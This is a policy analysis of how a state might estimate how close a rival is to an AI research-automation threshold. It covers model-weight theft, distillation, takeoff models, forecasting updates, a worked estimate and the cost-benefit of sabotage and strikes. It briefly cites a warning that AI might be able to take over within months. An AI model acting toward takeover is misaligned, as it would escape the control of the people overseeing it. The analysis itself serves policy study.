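Whoever steals a model still needs chips to run it. The weights alone of a model with 2.8 trillion weights, such as Kimi K3, would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips if each weight takes up one byte. Running 10,000 separate copies, the number in Hendrycks and colleagues' example of automated research, would take 350,000 chips. Fewer would be enough in practice, because one set of chips can handle many conversations at once. Even 350,000 is about an eighth of Zakaria's estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies, so a shortage of chips would limit China's use of a stolen model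 without preventing it. A small state or a criminal group could have the same file but be unable to run it at anything like that scale.

The thief also lacks the training data, the record of failed experiments and the staff who know why the model works, all of which affect how quickly it can build a successor. Until AI can do much research, stolen weights therefore improve the thief's current capabilities more than its rate of progress. But if the stolen model can do the work of AI researchers, the thief will also progress faster, as far as its chips allow.

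Suppose the leader is 16 months of progress short of the threshold and moving at twice the 2024–25 pace, so it will arrive in eight calendar months. Its rival is 24 months of progress short and moving at 1.5 times that pace, so it will arrive in 16 calendar months. If the rival steals the leader's best model, it too will be 16 months of progress short. At its old speed, it will then arrive in 16 ÷ 1.5, or just under 11, calendar months. The leader will still arrive first, but by less than three months instead of eight.

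### How well developers protect their weights

The research organisation RAND proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels describe the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
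| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

The last two levels matter most for the contest between the United States and China. RAND thought that reaching the fifth would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. The standard therefore fell short of RAND's fourth level.

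In the best-known loss of weights, someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta had begun sharing the weights with approved researchers. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of espionage. He had stolen trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them, for China's benefit. Such secrets could speed up a rival's AI development without giving it any model.

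Known cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens, because a thief copies the file and the owner still has the original. If the thief uses the model only inside a secret programme, outsiders may never see an output that points to the theft. The theft is a secret in Nye's sense, and a source inside the rival's programme could reveal it, but the leader cannot confirm or rule it out by studying its own model.

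### Adjusting the estimate

Test scores for a rival's released models already include whatever those models gained from distillation. An analyst who then adds a few months for copying counts that gain twice. Distillation matters more for predicting how fast the rival will improve, because some of its past progress depended on access to stronger models. That help should shrink if the leader blocks access, or as the rival catches up and has less to copy. It need not vanish at the frontier, though, because a model can surpass the one it was distilled from. Lambert recalls that one of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models was once ahead of the larger Opus models, and thinks it had learned much of its skill from versions of Opus.

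A stolen model may not show up in the scores. A leader that doubts its own security has to allow that its rival's best model may be as good as its own. In the example above, the rival needs 16 months if it has not stolen the model and just under 11 if it has. An analyst who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of theft could average the two and report about 15 months, but that figure would hide the shorter case, which would call for urgent action.

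Copying can also make a rival look faster than it is. An undetected theft or a large distillation campaign increases the rival's capability but not its known compute, so it looks like a research breakthrough. When K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* called America's lead "gone", though it also mentioned distillation and smuggled chips as possible causes. A government that mistook copied progress for a faster programme might expect that pace to continue and raise a false alarm.

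If the rival is advancing through its own research, its chips and laboratories determine how soon it reaches the capability jump, and those are the targets advocates of MAIM have in mind. If it is copying the leader's models, tighter security and control over access to them would slow it with far less risk of war than attacking those targets. Sabotaging a training run would not recover stolen weights, which the rival may have stored in several places.

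The leader can look for distillation in its own records before it decides. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. An analyst with those records could have known that part of MiniMax's next advance would come from Claude.

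## Turning the gap into months: competing models of takeoff

Copying changes a rival's position at once, but the time the rival still needs also depends on its future speed. Once AI does most of the research, that speed may change with each new model. Researchers who model takeoff disagree about whether it would keep rising and what would stop the rise. Their estimates of the time remaining differ by years, even when they agree on the rival's present position.

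### How better software can speed up research

Suppose an AI can do all of a project's research, and the project has a fixed stock of chips. If the AI finds a way to run itself twice as efficiently, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. The copies may find the next improvement sooner because there are more of them, or later because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

Economists' models sum up this contest in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Doubling efficiency therefore multiplies total research by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, which halves the time, so:

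time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. The first doubling in the table takes four months, half the doubling time that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
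| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 4.8 years | 18 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. If effective compute at the frontier grew 15-fold a year in 2024–25, this gain equals about 31 months of progress at that pace. A project that kept adding chips would need less time than the 18 years in the last row.

The formula describes a growing workforce of equally clever researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because a project could also use its research to make the AI more intelligent.

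### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has yet observed a project in which AI does all the research, so estimates of r come mostly from past research by humans. An analyst measures how much research people put into some kind of software and how much more efficient the software became. If efficiency doubled 1.4 times while total research doubled once, r was 1.4.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, an Oxford research organisation, built on such estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, says in its forecast *AI Futures Model* (2025) that Davidson and Houlden adjusted the historical figures upwards because research makes models more capable as well as cheaper to run. They let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at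 the low end of that range, and about 0.6 times as long at the high end.

Davidson and Houlden expect r to fall as software nears its limits, so in their model even a fast takeoff eventually slows. They still gave about a 60 per cent chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period.

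Part of the uncertainty comes from the record of past algorithmic progress. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 1.6-fold to tenfold, or from about two thirds of a doubling to more than three doublings. With the same figure for research input, the lowest and highest estimates imply values of r that differ by a factor of five. The past may also be a poor guide because human researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, so some of the progress credited to their labour may have come from the chips.

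### Whether scarce chips would slow the loop

The formula above assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and if their number doubles while the stock of chips stays fixed, each has half as much compute.

If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the Cobb–Douglas function Kwa used for Anthropic's staff, doubling the workforce raises research output by only 41 per cent. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r at 1.5, each doubling is 12 per cent longer than the last instead of 21 per cent shorter, and ten doublings take almost six years instead of 17 months. The loop would accelerate without new chips only if r were above 2.

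Limited compute would slow takeoff even more if useful experiments have to keep pace with the size of frontier models, as in the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model, but less if AI researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects that a company with a vast supply of AI labour would move towards research that needs less compute. This is one reason Lifland's own takeoff forecast is a little faster than the group's model implies.

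Anthropic's recent acceleration has not settled the argument. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute had little to do with the acceleration, but chips are also used for other things. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that compute for experiments was a likely driver. If so, part of the speed-up would fade once Anthropic could no longer add chips for experiments, however good its AI researchers became. An outsider would need to know how Anthropic divides its chips among training, experiments and customers, and that division is a secret in Nye's sense.

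### Ord's argument about generation time

With r at 1.5 and nothing to slow progress, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Few if any researchers expect that to happen. The formula must fail at some point, and Ord looks for the cause in what he calls the generation time, the time the project takes to complete one cycle of improvement, for example by designing and training a better model.

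Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined that AI had taken over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the second would take one year because the AI would think twice as fast, and the third would take half a year. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks fast enough for the total to stay finite. If generation times stop shrinking at some fixed minimum, this cannot happen, however much each generation improves.

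An agent can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving pre-training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. Ord therefore thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. He describes a takeoff in which progress starts at a human pace, accelerates as AI shortens generation times, continues at a steady but much faster machine pace, and finally levels off when it reaches the limits of algorithms, hardware or data.

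A minimum generation time would considerably slow the takeoff in the fastest row of the table. Suppose each round of the loop brings one doubling and no round can take less than two months, roughly the time DeepSeek's chips spent training V3. At r = 1.5, ten doublings then take about 24 months instead of 17. The AI Futures Project made a similar correction in August 2026, when it accounted for the training runs needed to put software improvements to use. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model.

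Slow rounds do not guarantee slow progress, however, because a single round could bring several doublings. Ord also warns that AI could multiply the pace of research to a dangerous level without any runaway growth.

Monitors would struggle to recognise a takeoff even with good data. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on returns over the whole future of the process, so Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. A capability measure could grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and continue that pattern forever without ever becoming infinite, although many readers of the economic models would infer that it was heading for infinity. Returns that look high enough for acceleration are only limited evidence of a coming explosion.

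The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon would go to infinity for a model that could do every task of a certain kind without error, even if the model lacked creativity or couldn't learn on the job.

Ord suggests requiring developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A foreign government could seek the same figures through spies, because the rival's engineers know how long a round takes today, although they do not know how short it can become.

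### The AI Futures Project's model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a takeoff in 2027. In the group's later model, AI first automates coding, then acquires what the group calls research taste, and finally improves itself without human help. Research taste is skill in choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A researcher with better taste gets more from each experiment, so a shortage of chips slows progress less.

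In the model's median case in December 2025, better taste alone did not produce a runaway takeoff, because each doubling of research speed took 20 per cent longer than the last. But the doublings got faster in 38 per cent of simulations. In 17 per cent of simulations, they sped up at least as sharply as in the group's earlier model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Growing compute and better coding would add to the speed in every case. After adjusting for what the model left out, Lifland put the chance of superintelligence within a year of the full automation of coding at 30 per cent, and within three years at 60 per cent.

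The group's dates for the start of takeoff have changed a great deal. The table gives the years by which Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached. The last row is an exception, where both call 2027 likely. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, reached roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

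| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | After 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, mainly because the group had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Adding experiment compute to the model accounted for about one year of the difference.

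In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

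*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as a rough lower bound, the same calculation would give more than 44 months and an arrival in 2030.

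Extrapolations of time horizons and of company revenue gave similar dates, and the AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### What changed in November

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI had raised Anthropic's rate of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4 per cent. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will at least match top experts at virtually every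 mental task before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

Their methods still disagree by more than a year:

- Keeping only the model's simulations that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if they must also match an estimate of 1.2 for May.
- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extrapolating Anthropic's own data on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
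- Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.

These methods rely heavily on evidence about one company, so they are not independent. If METR's figure is too high, or if Anthropic had a one-time gain, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why their previous model had failed, so the revised forecast may repeat the mistake.

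Other well-informed people had also expected less. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. It adds that, after METR's report, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might be able to take over within six to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

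The recent record gives some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18. But accuracy in forecasting benchmarks and products does not show who is right about a takeoff, because takeoff forecasts cannot be tested yet.

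Comparisons with the original scenario have swung too. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By November, the group judged that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, but a government that had planned around the first would have had to replace its schedule within nine months.

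### Limits outside AI research

Tadepalli's main objection to the November forecast concerns what happens after AI research is automated. An AI that is superhuman at AI research may still need data from medicine, business or war before it becomes superhuman in those fields, and collecting that data takes time. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research. Someone who already doubted that such automation leads quickly to general superintelligence has no reason in the report to change their mind.

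Ord also raises the possibility that even unlimited computing power would not produce a system that excels at tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. If so, a rival's AI could improve quickly at mathematics and programming but much more slowly at strategy or diplomacy.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep rising quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it must lead to superintelligence.

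Military power depends on such adaptation. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), sceptics point out that even a brilliant idea has to pass through procurement and production before anyone can use it. An AI might design a better missile defence in a week, but the state would still have to build the interceptors. On the other side, the paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

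These limits may give a deterring state extra time, depending on where it draws its red line. If the line is a fielded weapon, the rival's need to manufacture the weapon and get it to its armed forces may add months or years. There is no such delay if the line is the start of an intelligence recursion, because the rival can cross it by building only software. Cyberweapons also need far less production than missiles, so the delay would be shortest for the kind of attack that AI already does well.

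### How much warning the models allow

Suppose a state learns that a rival's AI has taken over all its research and has just completed a first doubling of software efficiency in four months. The rival would reach the threshold after four more doublings, equal to about 12 months of progress at the 2024–25 pace. Those doublings would take nine months if r is 1.5, 16 months if r is 1, and three years if r is 0.7. Across Forethought's full range for r, they would take anywhere from five months to more than 30 years, though new chips would shorten the slow cases considerably.

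In the fast cases, the state has little time to wait for more evidence. The second doubling takes 3.2 months if r is 1.5 and four months if r is 1. An analyst who can measure a doubling only to within three weeks either way cannot reliably tell these apart. The third takes 2.5 months if r is 1.5 and four if r is 1, a difference the analyst can detect, but by the end of that doubling the faster rival is less than four months from the threshold. If outsiders must also wait six to 15 weeks for each model's release before they can test it, they will find out with between a few days and about two months left.

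## Combining the estimates: a worked example

An analyst who has worked through the earlier steps has four estimates: how far the threshold lies above the public frontier, how far the rival's released models trail that frontier, how far its internal models are ahead of its released ones, and how fast it is moving. They combine like this:

time left = (threshold above public frontier + released-model gap − unreleased lead) ÷ speed

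The case below is fictional and its inputs are illustrative, though earlier findings suggest each range. Distances and speeds use the 2024–25 pace as their unit, as before.

| Input | Range | What suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold above the public frontier | 12 to 36 | Forecasts of when AI could replace AI researchers |
| Released-model gap | 4 to 9 | Tests of Chinese models in 2026 |
| Unreleased lead | 0 to 6 | Known delays before release, multiplied by speed |
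| Speed | 1 to 3 | METR's estimate for Anthropic, widened to include a rival that has not accelerated |

### How secure the inputs are

The threshold is the least certain estimate. A project that started at the public frontier in November 2026 and moved at double speed would cover 12 months of progress by May 2027 and 36 months by May 2028. That same November, Lifland and colleagues compared methods for forecasting when an AI could replace the best human researchers. The methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, so the example roughly follows their view.

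Many other experts would put the threshold much further away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a harder milestone than automating AI research, but that probably explains only part of the difference of more than 20 years.

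The evidence for the released-model gap is better. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 falls near the top of the example's range. Before Kimi K3 came out, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months, according to Axios.

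The low end of four months could also be too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. That conflicts with the deficit EconoTimes reported on an index from the same firm.

These lags are in calendar months. If the frontier has been moving at 1.4 times its old pace, 4 to 9 calendar months are equivalent to about 6 to 13 months of progress at the old pace. The example uses the calendar figures for simplicity, which makes the rival look slightly closer to the threshold than it should.

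### From 3 months to 45

The time left is shortest if the threshold is near and the rival is close behind the frontier, with a large unreleased lead and a high speed:

(12 + 4 − 6) ÷ 3 = 10 ÷ 3, or about 3 months

It is longest if all four inputs are at the other end of their ranges:

(36 + 9 − 0) ÷ 1 = 45 months

The longest time is more than 13 times the shortest, although no single input varies that much except the unreleased lead, which can be zero. To see which uncertainties matter most, suppose that the state learns the true value of one or more inputs while the others keep their ranges:

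| What the state learns | Shortest time left | Longest time left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 months | 45 months |
| The released-model gap is 6 | 4 | 42 |
| The unreleased lead is 3 | 4.3 | 42 |
| The threshold is 24 above the public frontier | 7.3 | 33 |
| The speed is 2 | 5 | 22.5 |
| The gap, the lead and the speed | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four | 13.5 | 13.5 |

Learning the exact gap between released models, which gets the most headlines, barely changes the estimate of how close the rival is. Learning the rival's speed changes it far more, because the calculation divides all the remaining months of progress by that speed.

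### What perfect spying leaves unknown

Suppose the state's spies are perfect, and they report a gap of 6, an unreleased lead of 3 and a speed of 2. The range shrinks to between (12 + 6 − 3) ÷ 2 = 7.5 months and (36 + 6 − 3) ÷ 2 = 19.5 months. More spying cannot shrink it further, because the remaining uncertainty is about where the threshold lies, and the rival's own engineers don't know that either.

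The uncertainties multiply, so the shares of the error due to secrets and to the mystery depend on which the state learns first. Spying has cut the width of the range from almost 42 months to 12, which puts the secrets' share at about 70 per cent and the mystery's at about 30. If the state had somehow learned the threshold first, the range would have narrowed by 16 months, and the mystery's share would be nearly 40 per cent.

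The remaining uncertainty also depends on what the spies find. If they reported a speed of 3, the range would be 5 to 13 months, and if they reported a speed of 1, it would be 15 to 39 months. The longest time is 2.6 times the shortest in both cases, so the range is narrower for a faster rival only because that rival has less time left.

### If the rival steals a model

Now suppose the rival steals an unreleased model 4 months of progress ahead of the public frontier. Its own best model was 3 months behind the frontier, so the theft moves it forward by 7 months of progress. At the same speed, the time left falls to between (12 − 4) ÷ 2 = 4 months and (36 − 4) ÷ 2 = 16 months.

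Both ends of the range fall by three and a half months, which cuts the lower end by nearly half and the upper end by less than a fifth. The theft therefore matters most if the threshold is near. A state unaware of the theft would still believe it had at least seven and a half months. If the stolen model also sped up the rival's research, raising its speed to 3, the range would be about 3 to 11 months.

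### Why the extremes are unlikely

The extremes of 3 and 45 months each require four inputs to be at their limits at once. If every value within each range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, there is a 90 per cent chance that the time left is between 7 and 28 months. The median is just under 14 months, and the chance that less than six months remain is about 2 per cent.

This reasoning helps much less once perfect spying has left only the threshold unknown. No other input can then offset an extreme value, so the 90 per cent range is about 8 to 19 months, hardly narrower than the full range.

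The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If AI can automate research more easily than most people expect, a dangerous acceleration may begin at a lower level of capability, and the rival may already be moving faster. If threshold and speed are independent, there is about a 6 per cent chance that the threshold is in the nearest quarter of its range (12 to 18) and the speed is in the fastest quarter of its range (2.5 to 3). If they always go together, the chance is 25 per cent. With both in those quarters, the rival would need less than 11 months, whatever its gap and its unreleased lead.

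Forecasters have erred in the same direction before. Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated recent progress, and admitted to the same mistake. Averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error they shared.

Other links between the inputs narrow the range. If the rival starts holding its models back for longer, its released models fall further behind the public frontier, but its unreleased models' lead over them grows by about as much. A 4-month gap with no lead puts the rival's best model 4 months behind the frontier, and a 9-month gap with a 6-month lead puts it 3 months behind. An analyst who treats the gap and the lead as independent gets a much wider range, from 9 months behind the frontier to 2 months ahead of it.

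An analyst can also use the gap to check the rival's speed, without secret intelligence. A rival with a speed of 1 would fall steadily further behind a frontier moving at 1.4. UK AISI's figures suggest that this has not happened. The midpoint of its range for the open-weight gap fell from 8 calendar months in 2025 to 5.5 in 2026. At a speed of 1.4, 5.5 calendar months is 7.7 months of progress, almost the same distance as before. If the rival has kept up with the frontier, its speed is at least 1.4 and the longest time left is 32 months instead of 45. The check is rough, because UK AISI measured only hacking and the 1.4 comes from a general index.

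### When the speed changes on the way

Even if a state knew everything about its rival's present position and speed, a later change in speed could widen the range of estimates. If the rival's speed doubles after six months, it needs about 7 to 13 months in total. If its speed halves instead, perhaps because it loses access to foreign chips, it needs 9 to 33. The state could therefore still face a range of 7 to 33 months, so 7.5 to 19.5 is close to the best case for an intelligence service.

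A sudden mobilisation could also speed up a rival's research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security figures, proposes tracking Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a government's decision to use its computing capacity for a national purpose and when that capacity is running. For a rival that has divided its chips among many companies, this figure would show how soon a surge could begin, but not how much it would speed up research.

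The inputs also have to refer to the same date. When an American company releases a better model, the public frontier moves closer to the threshold and the rival falls further behind that frontier. The rival's total distance to the threshold stays the same, because the rival has not moved. An analyst who updates the frontier's distance to the threshold but uses an estimate of the rival's gap from several months earlier will make the rival look closer to the threshold than it is.

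### Published estimates of a rival's progress

Published work tends to estimate one part of this calculation. In the AI section of its *Annual Threat Assessment*, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China the most capable competitor and says it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. That date is China's goal, and the section doesn't estimate how likely China is to achieve it or when it might develop a particular capability. The assessment is more specific about missiles, stating that before the war of 2026 Iran had space-launch vehicles it could use to develop a militarily viable intercontinental missile by 2035, if it decided to.

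Members of Congress have proposed more monitoring of China's AI progress. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026) describes a House draft that would require the State Department to report on China's progress towards AI that can do research and improve itself without human intervention. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have the Pentagon set up a cell to monitor progress towards AGI continuously. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) is a bill that would require a first report on China's advanced AI within 180 days and further reports annually for three years. In the example, a rival with seven and a half months left could reach the threshold between two annual reports.

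Researchers have often studied when advanced AI will arrive separately from who will have it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives no definitive timeline and excludes comparisons between countries. Chinese developers have discussed the race directly. Justin Lin, speaking as head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave odds on a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

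| Estimate | What it concerns | Range | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4's lag behind the frontier | About 8 months | Margin of error in the score worth about two weeks |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3's hacking ability | No figure in months | 95% intervals, wider for K3 than for other models |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35 to 65% |
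| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 | 25% by the first date, 75% by the second |
| Lin, in The Decoder | A Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic | Within 3 to 5 years | Under 20% |
| Pruet and colleagues | The debate over when much more capable AI will arrive | 2 to 10 years | No probability given |

The narrowest estimates cover only what testers can measure today and leave out the threshold and the speed. Lin's odds are for a rival overtaking the leader, but a deterring state would want to know whether the rival will reach a dangerous threshold, which it can do while still behind. In the example with perfect spying, the rival would reach that threshold within 20 months even if the leader moved just as fast and stayed ahead throughout.

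An analyst could take a forecast for the leading developer and add the rival's lag. If the leader made the jump in September 2027, a rival eight months behind would follow in May 2028, provided that the lag stayed the same. Theft could shorten the lag. Lifland and colleagues think that if American developers soon train an AI able to replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. In the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, other companies are three to nine months behind the American leader, and China then steals a leading model.

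Stated confidence has been a poor guide to how long an estimate will last. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident" in dates they brought sharply forward less than three months later. None of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would affect international security. Pruet and colleagues call the present range of uncertainties "so large as to be unhelpful". They also argue that knowing whether much more capable AI is two years away or ten matters little for deciding to act, because security institutions change too slowly for either. That may be true of reforming institutions, but a state deciding when to sabotage a project needs a much more precise date.

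Estimates of a rival may also have their own bias. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress for much of their haste in building the atomic bomb. The paper also cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI. Todd found that forecasts of AI in general have instead underestimated progress. An analyst could make both mistakes, placing the rival too close to the frontier while underestimating how fast it is moving. These errors would partly cancel out in the estimate of the time left, so the analyst could get a roughly correct date while being wrong about both the rival's position and its speed.

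## Whether not knowing makes deterrence steadier or more dangerous

A state that cannot tell whether its rival is seven months or twenty from an AI capability jump might attack early out of fear, or hold back because it lacks the evidence to justify an attack. The rival, in turn, does not know how much progress the state will tolerate. Analysts disagree about whether this uncertainty makes war more or less likely, partly because they treat attacking a rival's project and rushing one's own as a single decision. Uncertainty can encourage a state to attack while discouraging it from rushing.

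### The argument that ignorance provokes attacks

In AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that a frightened government may fear a missed warning more than a false alarm, because retaliation might harm it less than lasting domination by its rival. It may then attack on weak evidence instead of waiting for stronger evidence. Its rival can foresee this, so each side may conclude that it must attack first. Arnold doubts that spying would calm them, because the access that lets a spy monitor a project can also let the spy steal from it.

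Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised similar worries in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary on the MAIM proposal. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, or that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. They also warned that each side would watch the other so closely, and with so much room for misperception, that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

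These objections partly offset each other. If an attack would probably fail, even a frightened government has less reason to launch one.

### When a strike is worth its cost

Suppose a state loses 10 units if it strikes the rival's project and 100 if the rival overtakes it. If the strike is certain to work, striking has the lower expected loss once the chance of being overtaken passes 10 per cent. At 11 per cent, the state would strike even though 89 out of 100 such strikes would hit a rival that was never going to overtake it.

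If the strike can fail, the state may pay for the strike and lose the 100 as well. The chance of the rival overtaking it then has to be higher before striking pays:

chance needed = cost of striking ÷ (chance that the strike works × loss if overtaken)

The last column of the table adds a 10 per cent chance of retaliation, in which the state loses 200. This raises its expected loss from 10 to 30 if it strikes.

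| Chance that the strike works | Chance needed without retaliation | Chance needed with possible retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 25% | 40% | Never worth it |
| 10% | 100% | Never worth it |

A strike that merely delays the rival works only if the delay is long enough for the state to catch up or reach an agreement. Against a nuclear power with many data centres and backup copies of its models, the lower rows seem more realistic than the top one.

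A nervous government might begin covert sabotage on slight suspicion, long before it would consider missiles. If tampering with a training run costs 1 unit and works one time in five, it is worthwhile once the chance of the rival overtaking the state passes 5 per cent. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Karl Mueller warns that victims may struggle to identify who sabotaged them. That weakens the threat of punishment that might otherwise prevent such attacks.

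The calculation so far treats the choice as now or never, but a state can often wait and learn more. Suppose it sees a 15 per cent chance that the rival is close, and will know for certain in a month. If the rival is not close, waiting costs nothing. If it is, the state can strike next month for 10, unless the rival has already crossed the threshold. Suppose a close rival has a one-in-five chance of crossing during that month. The expected cost of waiting is then:

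0.15 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) = 4.2

That is less than half the loss from striking at once. Striking at once is better only if a close rival has more than about a 63 per cent chance of crossing within the month. Arnold's argument is therefore strongest for a very fast takeoff, or when waiting would bring no useful information. Spies may uncover a secret within a month, but where the threshold lies may remain unknown until the rival has passed it.

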